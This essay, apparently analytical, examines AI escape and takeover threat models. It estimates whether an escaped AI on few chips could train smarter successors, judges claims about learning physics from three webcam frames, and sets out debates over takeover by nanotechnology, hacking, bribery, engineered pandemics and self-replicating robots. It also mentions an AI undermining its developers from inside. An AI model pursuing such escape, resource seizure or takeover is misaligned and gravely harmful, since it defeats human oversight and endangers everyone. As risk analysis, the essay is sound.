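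They also disagree about whether developers could combine the new AI with language models. Greenblatt expects them to, and thinks this would produce useful systems earlier and make capabilities rise more gradually. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder the new AI, just as a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard would find it harder to notice what she didn't understand. He compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played respectably until a different method overtook them. Greenblatt points out that, if this comparison holds, language models would automate a substantial part of human work first. The new method would then overtake them over a year or two using vast resources, which is far from the scenario of a brain in a basement.

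Greenblatt has the stronger argument about large clusters. They already exist, and anyone with a promising but inefficient method would have good reason to use one. Byrnes's scenario requires either that the weaker versions be useless even on a large cluster or that the people who have them don't try using one. Either is possible, but Byrnes gives more reasons to think that a better method exists than to think that it would skip the stage of working only on a large cluster.

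### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers can measure how quickly better methods have reduced the compute needed for training so far. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that these measurements usually include gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared how well hundreds of language models from the previous decade predicted text with how much compute their training had used. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. For the whole training process, including the stages after a model has learned to predict text, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists one estimate of a factor of 3.5 a year and another of 10.

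MIRI published a much higher figure in December 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The fall is a factor of 60 by one summary of the data and 16 by the median. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, so the headline figure is far from certain.

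These high rates may not apply to an AI working alone. As with the small models that run on gaming cards, part of the gain may come from tuning to the tests and from distillation, which means training on a larger model's output. A distilled model takes little compute to train only because somebody has already trained the large one. An isolated superintelligence could write training material for its successor, but this would help it more in making a copy of itself that needs less compute than in making something much smarter. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that better data accounts for a large part of what people call algorithmic progress, though Millidge says he is mostly going by experience.

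Byrnes reached a similar conclusion after his exchange with Greenblatt. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that since 2018 researchers have improved the core learning method by less than a factor of ten, apart from the introduction of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He stresses that he is no expert on training them. As a check, he uses a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, while Karpathy's model costs $73 to train. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold fall into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the cost fell by a factor of 100 in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year.

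Slow progress of this kind makes it less likely that language models will soon be small enough to run on a gaming card. Byrnes nevertheless thinks it supports his view of what comes after them. If researchers usually get close to the best version of a method soon after they find it, a new method would also mature quickly. The inference is reasonable, though he admits that one kind of AI is weak evidence about another. The Transformer was also expensive to develop fully, because its advantages grew with the size of the model.

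### Improvements that only work at scale

Ho's team had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where those gains came from. They trained small models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made a small modern model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the main design before the Transformer. They estimate that including other improvements from the literature would keep the total gain for small models below 100-fold.

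They then compared the two designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. They take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the 2023 budget on the trend for notable models, well below GPT-4's. Extrapolated to that budget, the Transformer's advantage is 352 times. The other large gain came in 2022, when researchers corrected how they divided compute between bigger models and more data. The correction made little difference in small runs but reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360 times, still 6.5 times less than Ho's.

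This matters for an AI with few chips, because if most of the progress came from methods that help only in large runs, someone with a gaming PC has gained much less from it than a company with a data centre. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues find that better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they would expect from ten years of better chips. An AI that could only run small experiments might also miss the best ideas, because some of them look unremarkable or even harmful at small scale.

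Their experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 extend the trend far beyond what they tested. Those figures also depend heavily on how steeply the LSTM improves. The team ran no experiments on data. But the main result, that the Transformer helps more in larger runs, agrees with earlier work on speech recognition.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the result to the question of how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing. It puts the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400 times, which differs from the total above. If every training run had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155 times, mostly from the switch to the Transformer, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. This suggests that progress at fixed compute would be slower than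 the usual estimates imply. However, Forethought adds that larger runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, so a company that stopped adding chips after reaching a huge scale might still have many left to find. Those improvements would help an AI in the largest data centre but not one on a stolen server.

### From a data centre to a gaming card

Suppose that the first AI at some dangerous level takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 25 times as much as GPT-4. An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year performs 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 190,000 times less. The number of years until one card can train the same AI in a year depends on the rate of improvement. It equals the logarithm of 190,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor.

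| Fall in training compute per year | Basis for the rate | Years until one card is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues' result for small models, as Cunningham and colleagues summarise it | 30 |
| 3× | Close to Ho and colleagues' estimate | 11 |
| 6× | A middle value, for comparison | 7 |
| 10× | The higher of the two estimates for the whole training process | 5 |
| 60× | The highest figure in MIRI's analysis | 3 |

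The same method gives a rough test of Greenblatt's claim that large clusters will come first by more than a year. He imagines an early version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as the brain. If efficiency improved 3 times a year, closing that gap would take more than six years, and even at 60 times a year it would take about 20 months. Closing it in less than a year would require a rate of more than 1,000 times a year. No measured rate is close to that, though Byrnes would object that all of these rates come from language models.

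The table assumes a fixed level of ability. If 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP produces a weak superintelligence and an overwhelming one takes 1,000 times more, the overwhelming one arrives six years later at a gain of 3 times a year. The table also assumes that the gains carry over to small training runs, which Gundlach's results make doubtful for anything above the first row. A real card would fall short of its peak speed and might not have enough memory. But using a hundred cards would cut the wait at 3 times a year from 11 years to about 7.

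The weakest assumption is that the rate stays steady. If AIs did the research and made it ten times as fast, the 11 years would shrink to about 13 months. The next question is whether they could do that without much more compute.

### Whether research can speed up without more compute

Cunningham and colleagues study this with economic models of research. They let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given ability halves. Suppose A is 1 and a year's research adds 1 to it, which is growth of 100%. If the same research adds only 1.5 once A has reached 2, growth has fallen to 75% and progress is slowing. If it adds 3 instead, growth has risen to 150%, and progress will keep speeding up even with no extra people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires each doubling of A to more than double what research adds per year.

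A affects research in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AIs, which are better at research. In the basic model, progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in research output when A rises by 1% and the AIs' abilities stay the same, b is the percentage change in research output when AI ability rises by 1%, and c is the percentage change in AI ability when A rises by 1%. With made-up values of 0.4 for a, 1.5 for b and 0.3 for c, a + bc is 0.85 and progress slows down. If AIs become more useful to researchers and b rises to 2.5, the sum is 1.15 and progress speeds up. The sum is similar to Yudkowsky's k, but b can rise gradually, as Christiano expects, and it can fall again if research runs short of something else.

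The paper roughly estimates that AI progress is still below the threshold at which it would sustain its own acceleration. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Reaching the threshold would require each extra point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The paper describes the uncertainty as vast and says the figure has probably been rising, so it doesn't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

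A shortage of compute for experiments could slow the development of far smarter AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research compute on the final training runs of its products and the rest on experiments and other training. A million extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips if every new idea needed a test on many chips, but not if good judgement could replace most of the tests. One study tried to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other, but its results were inconclusive.

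Progress can also stall because AIs help with only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AIs reduce the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5. A second hundredfold reduction in the same process saves less than half a unit. The authors therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a while and then slows down until AIs learn to improve the part that is holding it back.

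All of this concerns companies with very large clusters. Even if their compute stopped growing, they would have far more than a stolen server provides. A weak superintelligence with eight data-centre GPUs could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If training a successor would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with current methods, it would first have to make training 2,000 times more efficient to do it in a year. Reaching that efficiency would take about seven years if efficiency tripled every year. Using Byrnes's figure for the compute needed to run one copy, it could run 80 copies of itself to do the research, but chips running copies can't train models or test ideas at the same time. It also couldn't test its ideas at the scale where the most valuable past improvements showed their benefits.

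That doesn't make it impossible. A researcher much better than any human might need very few experiments, and a new method of the kind Byrnes expects could mean the starting figure is far too high. But there is no measured example of such a large gain on so little hardware. An AI in that position would have a strong reason to look for more chips, as the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario does.

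## How much an AI can learn from little data

An AI with few chips could make up for much of that shortage if it needed hardly any experiments. Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much a good enough mind could work out from a few observations.

### The flickering stars

Yudkowsky made his case in his May 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. It takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Each change encodes one bit, so Earth receives one bit per second.

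The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid 512 groups wide. When the stars stop after a month and a half, the grid has 256 rows. The whole message is 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256), or about half a megabyte.

Almost all the brainpower on Earth goes into studying the grid. To guard against theories that fit only what people have already seen, teachers show brilliant students just the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Two theories survive, one treating the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and the other treating it as a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes by simple fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years later. It is consistent with the five-dimensional objects having moved slightly, and it rules out the leading automaton theories. A third grid, ten years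 after that, shows how the movements change, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. In the passage critics remember, he then claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" (one that revises its probabilities correctly as evidence comes in) watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The AI might still prefer Newton's theory, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". If the AI saw a bent blade of grass, the first frame might be enough. A summary reposted as *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes the weaker claim that a huge team could use one or two frames to work out something like Galileo's rule that falling objects accelerate steadily.

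The people in the story make up for having little data with an enormous amount of thought. Suppose a million of them study each grid for ten years, and each brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure Byrnes uses. That comes to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP per grid, about 1,500 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. An RTX 4090 would need 12 million years to do that much computation. A better mind might reach the same conclusions with far less, but the story gives no reason to think it would need only a little. The people also still rely on experiments. They later read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments in them than the aliens had.

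### The limit Yudkowsky accepts

Readers sometimes told Yudkowsky that there must be a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, but complains that people who hear that a quantity has a limit assume the limit must be of a familiar size. The limit he gives is that nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty ideal bits could therefore pick out one possibility in a million, and the 4,194,304 bits in one grid could pick out one in 10¹²⁶²⁶¹¹. If the laws of physics take a few thousand bits to write down, one grid would hold enough bits to identify them hundreds of times over.

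He accepts two other restrictions, which pose more of a problem for his argument. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. A webcam may record millions of bits per second, but most of them repeat the previous frame, and many of the rest concern the colour of the apple or the noise in the sensor. The halving rule limits what an ideal bit could do, but it doesn't determine how many of the webcam's actual bits relate to gravity.

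Yudkowsky's standard of perfect learning is Solomonoff induction. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express and favours shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It then drops the programs that contradict the data and predicts with the rest. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine doing this with "infinite computing power", and no finite computer can do it exactly. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen typed letters. If testing each one took a single operation, an RTX 4090 graphics card would need almost 500 million years to test them all. A real learner has to guess which hypotheses are worth trying, and it can miss the right one even when the data strongly favour it.

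Yudkowsky doesn't claim that anyone could reach this standard. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close. His argument requires only that human scientists fall far short of the limit, and the arithmetic supports that. It doesn't establish how much compute an AI would need to learn more from the same data than they do.

A reader of *That Alien Message* asked for someone to test the claim by giving a computable approximation of the ideal learner a picture of a bent blade of grass, or three frames of a ball, and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity. The reply was that by the time anyone had an AI capable of this, they would either have solved alignment already or be as good as dead. That may be true, but the claim still has no experimental support.

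People have tried decoding small messages. The astrophysicist René Heller wrote an imitation alien message of 1,902,341 bits, the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757. This suggests seven pictures of 359 by 757 dots, and a participant in the forum thread *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge* decoded the message in a few hours. In May 2023, a European spacecraft sent another message from Mars as part of an art project. According to a European Space Agency report quoted on Slashdot, 5,000 volunteers needed ten days to extract it from the radio signal. It then took a year to find out what the message referred to, when a father and daughter recognised its clusters of dots as five amino acids. Humans wrote both messages for other humans, so a real alien message should be harder to decode.

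### The physicist's reply

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal responds to the passage about the apple. He grants that one image rules out a vast number of possible worlds. He also grants that from two images of a slightly rotated apple, an AI could guess that the objects are solid and three-dimensional, because points near the middle move further than points near the edge, and that three frames could suggest acceleration. But he thinks the returns fall quickly, because frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

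The fall of a single apple is even less informative than this suggests. Three positions give one estimate of its acceleration, but any three positions fit a steady acceleration perfectly, so the AI would need a fourth to check whether the acceleration was steady.

titotal's best argument is that falling apples look like evidence against Newton. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side fall straight down and show no sign of moving together. By Newton's own law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, roughly seven billion times greater. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century, he had to build a special balance, use a ball of 160 kilograms and shield the whole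 apparatus from the wind. Nobody makes such a measurement by accident while filming fruit.

To explain the fall with Newton's law, the AI would have to assume an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. A simpler explanation would be that the ground pulls on things with a constant force, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. The AI couldn't tell whether the attraction weakens with the square of the distance or in some other way, because nothing in view moves far enough. titotal admits at the end that both of his example pictures came from computer graphics whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that confidently deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the rules that produced them.

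Some readers defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that a photograph records more than an apple's motion. It also shows how light bends, scatters and splits into colours, which is a clue to electromagnetism, Einstein's own route to relativity. titotal replied that a webcam reduces the light to three numbers per pixel, from which nobody can reconstruct a spectrum. Other defenders argued that an inverse-square law is a natural guess for anyone who knows that space has three dimensions, since an influence spreading from a point weakens at that rate.

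Titotal's spaceship example also supports Yudkowsky's case more than titotal intended. Einstein started from the observation that nobody in a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. An AI that listed both explanations for the falling apple would have one of the main ideas of general relativity available, but would still lack the theory of light and motion that Einstein combined it with.

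### How much three frames favour Einstein

The frames can contribute little evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by a fraction on the order of GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one part in a billion. A camera with a thousand pixels across the scene can resolve about one part in a thousand, so the effect is about a million times smaller than a pixel.

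Bayes's rule gives the odds after seeing the frames:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the frames under Einstein ÷ probability of the frames under Newton)

If errors of about one pixel follow a bell curve, each independent measurement of the apple's position gives an average of ½ × (10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻³)² = 5 × 10⁻¹³ units of evidence. Doubling the odds takes 0.69 units, or 1.4 trillion measurements. With one measurement per frame at 30 frames per second, the webcam would have to record falling apples for about 1,500 years. Even this estimate is too favorable to Yudkowsky, because the AI doesn't know the exact strength of gravity at the camera's location, and a tiny change to that number would let Newton's theory fit equally well.

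So the three frames barely change the odds, which depend almost entirely on the AI's initial preference for simple theories. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, its odds are about one in a million. If the two are equally short, the odds are even. Yudkowsky's defenders tend to think they are equally short. Einstein's equations are compact for anyone who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces, and they predict Newton's law wherever gravity is weak, so an observation there that fits one theory also fits the other. The defenders add that being easier to calculate with doesn't make Newton's theory a shorter description of nature. titotal finds it hard to believe that general relativity would seem so simple to an AI that has seen only three pictures, because it was the natural choice for someone who already knew the laws of electromagnetism and the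 experiments on the speed of light.

Yudkowsky's claim holds if read literally, because he says only that general relativity would be among the AI's hypotheses. titotal argues against a stronger claim, that the AI would have good reason to believe the theory, and he is right that it wouldn't. The difference matters once the AI tries to build something. For example, relativity makes the clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day, and engineers have to correct for it. An AI with a dozen theories of gravity would have a dozen different corrections and would need to measure something to choose among them.

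But it might not have to measure much. Einstein's theory predicts that the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as a calculation based on Newton's, so one good set of eclipse photographs can largely decide between them. A mind that thinks of the right hypotheses early can go straight to the experiment that distinguishes them, while people might do a hundred others first. This version of Yudkowsky's point is more modest and more believable, and titotal accepts something close to it. He expects that an AI given the same experimental results as people would work out the laws of physics far faster than they did. He also points out that no real AI would have as little information as the one with the webcam. It would have read the textbooks, so it would have difficulty with things that nobody has measured yet.

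### Practice games and real experiments

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2022, in the first item of *AGI Ruin*. His example is again a program that taught itself Go. AlphaZero passed the human level even though it had no better human players to learn from. He concludes that AGI will not be limited to human ability or human learning speed. A much smarter AI, he argues, could learn from less evidence than people need, and he repeats the halving rule to show how high the theoretical limit is.

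The example supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. AlphaGo Zero, the closely related program that needed three days, played 4.9 million games against itself in that time. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need about 560 years to play that many. The program learned from much more experience than any human champion, and it could easily generate that experience itself because a practice game on a computer is a real game of Go.

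Biologists cannot practise on a living cell in this way. They can simulate parts of one, but a simulation contains only what its makers put into it, and an AI that practises there may become expert at exploiting its mistakes. To find out whether a drug works, somebody has to give it to cells, animals or people and wait. Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2 against people who thought that predicting the shapes of proteins would need planet-sized computers. The program succeeded with modest compute, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

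Yudkowsky recognises that AIs can't practise as freely outside games. In the eleventh item of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that nobody could train an AI through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. He infers that an AI able to build it must generalise far beyond anything it has practised. Christiano expects developers to get around this problem. In the fifteenth disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that early AIs will probably train on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine these skills in large projects, at first with many people involved.

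His twenty-second disagreement is about what such minds will know. Yudkowsky, as he reads him, is fairly confident that AIs will be very alien and will understand many things about the world that people don't. Christiano finds this unclear. He thinks it quite possible that AIs will gain most of their scientific knowledge by explicit reasoning and inquiry that people would recognise as science, even if the minds doing it are very different from ours. He adds that AIs will be fast and cheap to run, which should let them transform the world well before they need a superhuman understanding of most of it. (He later withdrew a further claim, that they would by then have made human work on alignment obsolete.)

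Yudkowsky and Christiano can both be right. Yudkowsky says the limit on learning from little data is not at the human level, and Christiano describes how the first powerful systems might work below whatever limit there is. They disagree about how much the need for experiments will slow those systems down. Suppose a research project takes people 1,000 days, half spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster but needs the same experiments, one after another, takes about 500 days. If it also needs only a tenth as many experiments, it takes about 50. Faster thinking alone can at most halve the time, so any further saving has to come from learning more from each experiment or running more of them at once.

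### How much data people and models use

Today's language models need far more text than people do. Cannell estimates that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text as GPT-3. That estimate is on the cautious side, since a 13-year-old has heard or read something like 100 million words, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or more than 2,000 times as many words.

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. At a million bits per second, the senses deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ bits in 13 years, dozens of times more than the text GPT-3 learned from. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, though, and Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, still became a successful writer. Evolution also gave children brains already suited to learning. It is therefore hard to say exactly how much more efficient people are, but it is almost certainly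 possible to learn language from far less text than current models use.

Compute can replace some of the missing data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues fixed the amount of text at 200 million tokens and let the compute grow. They trained larger models on the same text many times, used much stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combined the predictions of several models. Extrapolating their results to unlimited compute, they estimate that the usual method would need about five times as much text to do as well. A fivefold saving is useful, but it is small next to the gap in data between GPT-3 and a child. It also takes much more compute, as one would expect from Solomonoff's ideal, and an AI with few chips would struggle to supply that.

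### Proofs, proteins and a disputed enzyme

In mathematics, AI needs hardly any data from the world. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can attempt millions of problems and learn from the ones it solves, much as AlphaZero learned from games against itself. Progress has been fast, and by July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that AI can learn a lot by reasoning alone in subjects where answers are easy to check, but much weaker evidence about subjects where checking means running an experiment.

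Protein design gives a rough measure of how many experiments an AI can save. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which its Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first instructions. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, outside companies tested the designs in the laboratory. With two models, 26.7% and 22.6% of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical project. At those rates, Claude needs about four tests for each success instead of the typical seven to ten.

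So the AI cut the number of experiments roughly in half, or slightly more. The comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, since researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* predicts better results when experts guide the model. The report gives success rates from 90% on some targets to zero on others. These early systems are far from superintelligent, but none of the results resembles learning a law of nature from three frames of video.

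A month later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described the first results of a biology laboratory the company had set up that spring. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists did the laboratory work, and other researchers had not yet reviewed the results.

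According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system.

Whether Claude discovered the enzyme system on its own is in dispute, and nobody outside Anthropic has been able to settle the question. Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The team had studied the system for four years without publishing. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or whether his group's work partly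 guided it. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, Anthropic says that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system, that it did not train Claude on users' input, and that its biologists have no access to records of that input.

If Mestre's suspicion is correct, the case shows little about what an AI can discover unaided. If Anthropic is correct, the agents did in 21 hours what might have taken an expert weeks or months. But they used about 20,000 agent-hours and searched a large collection of DNA that laboratories had already sequenced. Finding a pattern that people had overlooked in plentiful data is a different skill from learning a lot from little data. Anthropic itself says that the system's function is still unknown and that finding it will take further experiments.

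## What an AI with few means could do in the world

An AI can affect the world only if people or machines act on its output. In the second item of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that a capable enough AI would find this step easy. He writes that it could use "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" to work its way up to overpowering abilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. An internet connection would be such a channel, and regular conversations with people might be too.

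### Nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's usual example is nanotechnology. In his scenario, the AI gets online and has people who don't know they are dealing with an AI make the first few parts. It uses those parts to make better ones, until it has microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread everywhere and kill everyone at the same moment.

Yudkowsky means the molecular machine scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Engineers, notably K. Eric Drexler, have worked out in some detail what such machines could do without breaking any law of physics, and Yudkowsky thinks even that would be enough. A superintelligence might find something better that nobody has thought of. Showing that this plan would fail therefore wouldn't refute his general claim, though it would remove the only detailed example.

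Self-copying machinery on this scale is possible, because algae already copy themselves with sunlight, water, air and a few minerals. The claim that an AI could design a new kind with hardly any tests is more doubtful. Yudkowsky points out in item 11 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at destroying all the world's GPUs, because people would notice. An AI building nanomachines in secret would have the same problem, since each round of laboratory tests could make somebody suspicious. Yudkowsky expects it to need few rounds, but nobody has tested that on a problem like this one.

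In the third item of his list, Yudkowsky counts an AI as dangerous even without nanotechnology if it can build something smarter than itself on the computers it can break into, or if it can manipulate people like machinery and has any two-way contact with them.

Ngo wrote that AIs would surpass humans at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many types of research, with much less general intelligence than people had thought necessary. In September 2021, Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with the idea that an AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends, but he was less willing to accept that an AI might design nanomachinery before then. He called these different orders of problem, and thought it no coincidence that only nanomachinery offers a way to decisively change the course of events.

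A computer can check a proof, whereas a nanomachine has to work among countless other molecules that nobody has fully measured. In drawing this distinction, Yudkowsky concedes to Christiano that there could be a period in which AIs do some of the hardest intellectual work better than anyone and still can't overpower humanity. But he expects little help from that period, because no proof would stop somebody else from building a more dangerous AI.

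Ngo also thought that being able to answer questions was far from being able to act in the world. He guessed that getting an AI trained only to answer questions to match people at practical tasks would be more like teaching science to chimpanzees than like teaching adults a new subject. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects its output to a motor. This disagreement matters less now that developers train AIs to act as well as to answer questions.

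### Weaker systems first

Christiano objects to the nanotechnology story because he expects weaker AIs to have already killed people in duller ways or greatly advanced human research. If he is right, a plan that would take few resources today might take many more by the time an AI can design nanomachines. In the fifth disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that aligned AIs could consume the "free energy" that a misaligned one might have used to grow explosively. For example, if earlier AIs have found the easy flaws in the world's software and people have repaired them, a later AI can't use those flaws to take over computers.

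That depends on how quickly people put better defences in place. Attackers can exploit a software flaw on any machine that hasn't been updated, and many machines go without updates for years. Yudkowsky also expects that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five other groups will be able to, and that later groups will need a smaller and smaller share of the world's compute. He could therefore be right about later AIs even if Christiano is right about the first dangerous one.

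Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. An escaped AI with a few chips would have fewer resources than a developer and would face the same governments.

But an AI might not have to build its own machines. Christiano thinks it would probably take less than a year to go from AI working only in research and development to "killer robots everywhere". If armies and companies build the robots and put AIs in charge of them, a misaligned AI could have enormous physical power from the start.

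### Power, parts and people

In 2025, Byrnes discussed with a commenter whether an AI could manage without human industry. The commenter thought many people who fear AI tacitly assume that a superintelligence could ignore logistics, such as getting power and parts where they are needed. Nanotechnology might remove this problem by letting machines make what they need on the spot. The commenter did not rule this out, but expected it to take at least a year of physical experiments, because failed experiments, unlike lost practice games, use up time and materials. Until then, an AI would depend on data centres and power stations that people run. It would have more reason to undermine its developers from inside than to escape, and the developers would have a better chance of catching it.

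Byrnes replied that an AI could take over without any exotic nanotechnology. He thinks it could earn or steal a lot of money and break into nearly every computer in the world within days or weeks. It could then hire, bribe, persuade, threaten or trick people, mainly to get them to stop rival AIs and cause pandemics. If the power grid failed as a result, the AI could rebuild from scrap as long as it still had one chip connected to a solar panel and one remotely controlled robot that could build more robots.

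The commenter answered that the robots and panels depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Unless AIs had automated the economy first, they might need 300 to 3,000 years or more before they could keep producing robots.

Byrnes then simplified the case by supposing that everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as capable as von Neumann on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and graphics cards reportedly last for decades. The robots can repair each other and collect more chips from houses and data centres, and every chip with a panel can run another copy of the AI. The copies would need a long time to become able to manufacture chips, but they could wait. Byrnes added that a chip industry could be far simpler than today's if it didn't have to be cheap, because some slow machines are much easier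 to build than the fast ones that companies use.

When the commenter objected that the grid would collapse within days, Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels for that reason. Many home panels shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries and common parts. The commenter had missed the assumption about solar panels, and conceded that such an AI could slowly and painfully rebuild its supply chains.

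The number of solar panels the AI would need depends on how much compute it takes to run one mind. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, while a typical home panel produces about 400 watts in full sun and perhaps 70 on average over day and night. Running one card continuously therefore takes six or seven panels and a battery. If a mind needs a hundred cards, as Cannell estimates, it takes about 650 panels. If it needs about 3,600 cards, the equivalent of the Metaculus median, it takes more than 20,000. The AI could think more slowly on fewer panels, but it could survive on the panels of one house's roof only under Byrnes's low estimate.

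The speed of the recovery depends on how quickly robots could build more robots. Going from two to a million takes 19 doublings, which is just under five years if each doubling takes three months and 38 years if each takes two years. Byrnes mentions that cheap robots built by students can already make coffee and cook a meal when a person controls them. This gives his argument some support, but cooking a meal is much easier for a robot than building a working copy of itself from scrap.

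Byrnes's scenario requires that a mind can run on very few chips, that robots can build more robots from salvage, and that people are dead or too weak to interfere. The commenter assumes that the first dangerous AI will need much more compute and that nanotechnology will need long experiments. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed more about how soon an AI could take over than about whether it could. The timing mattered to the commenter because AIs that are still under control might use the extra time for alignment research.

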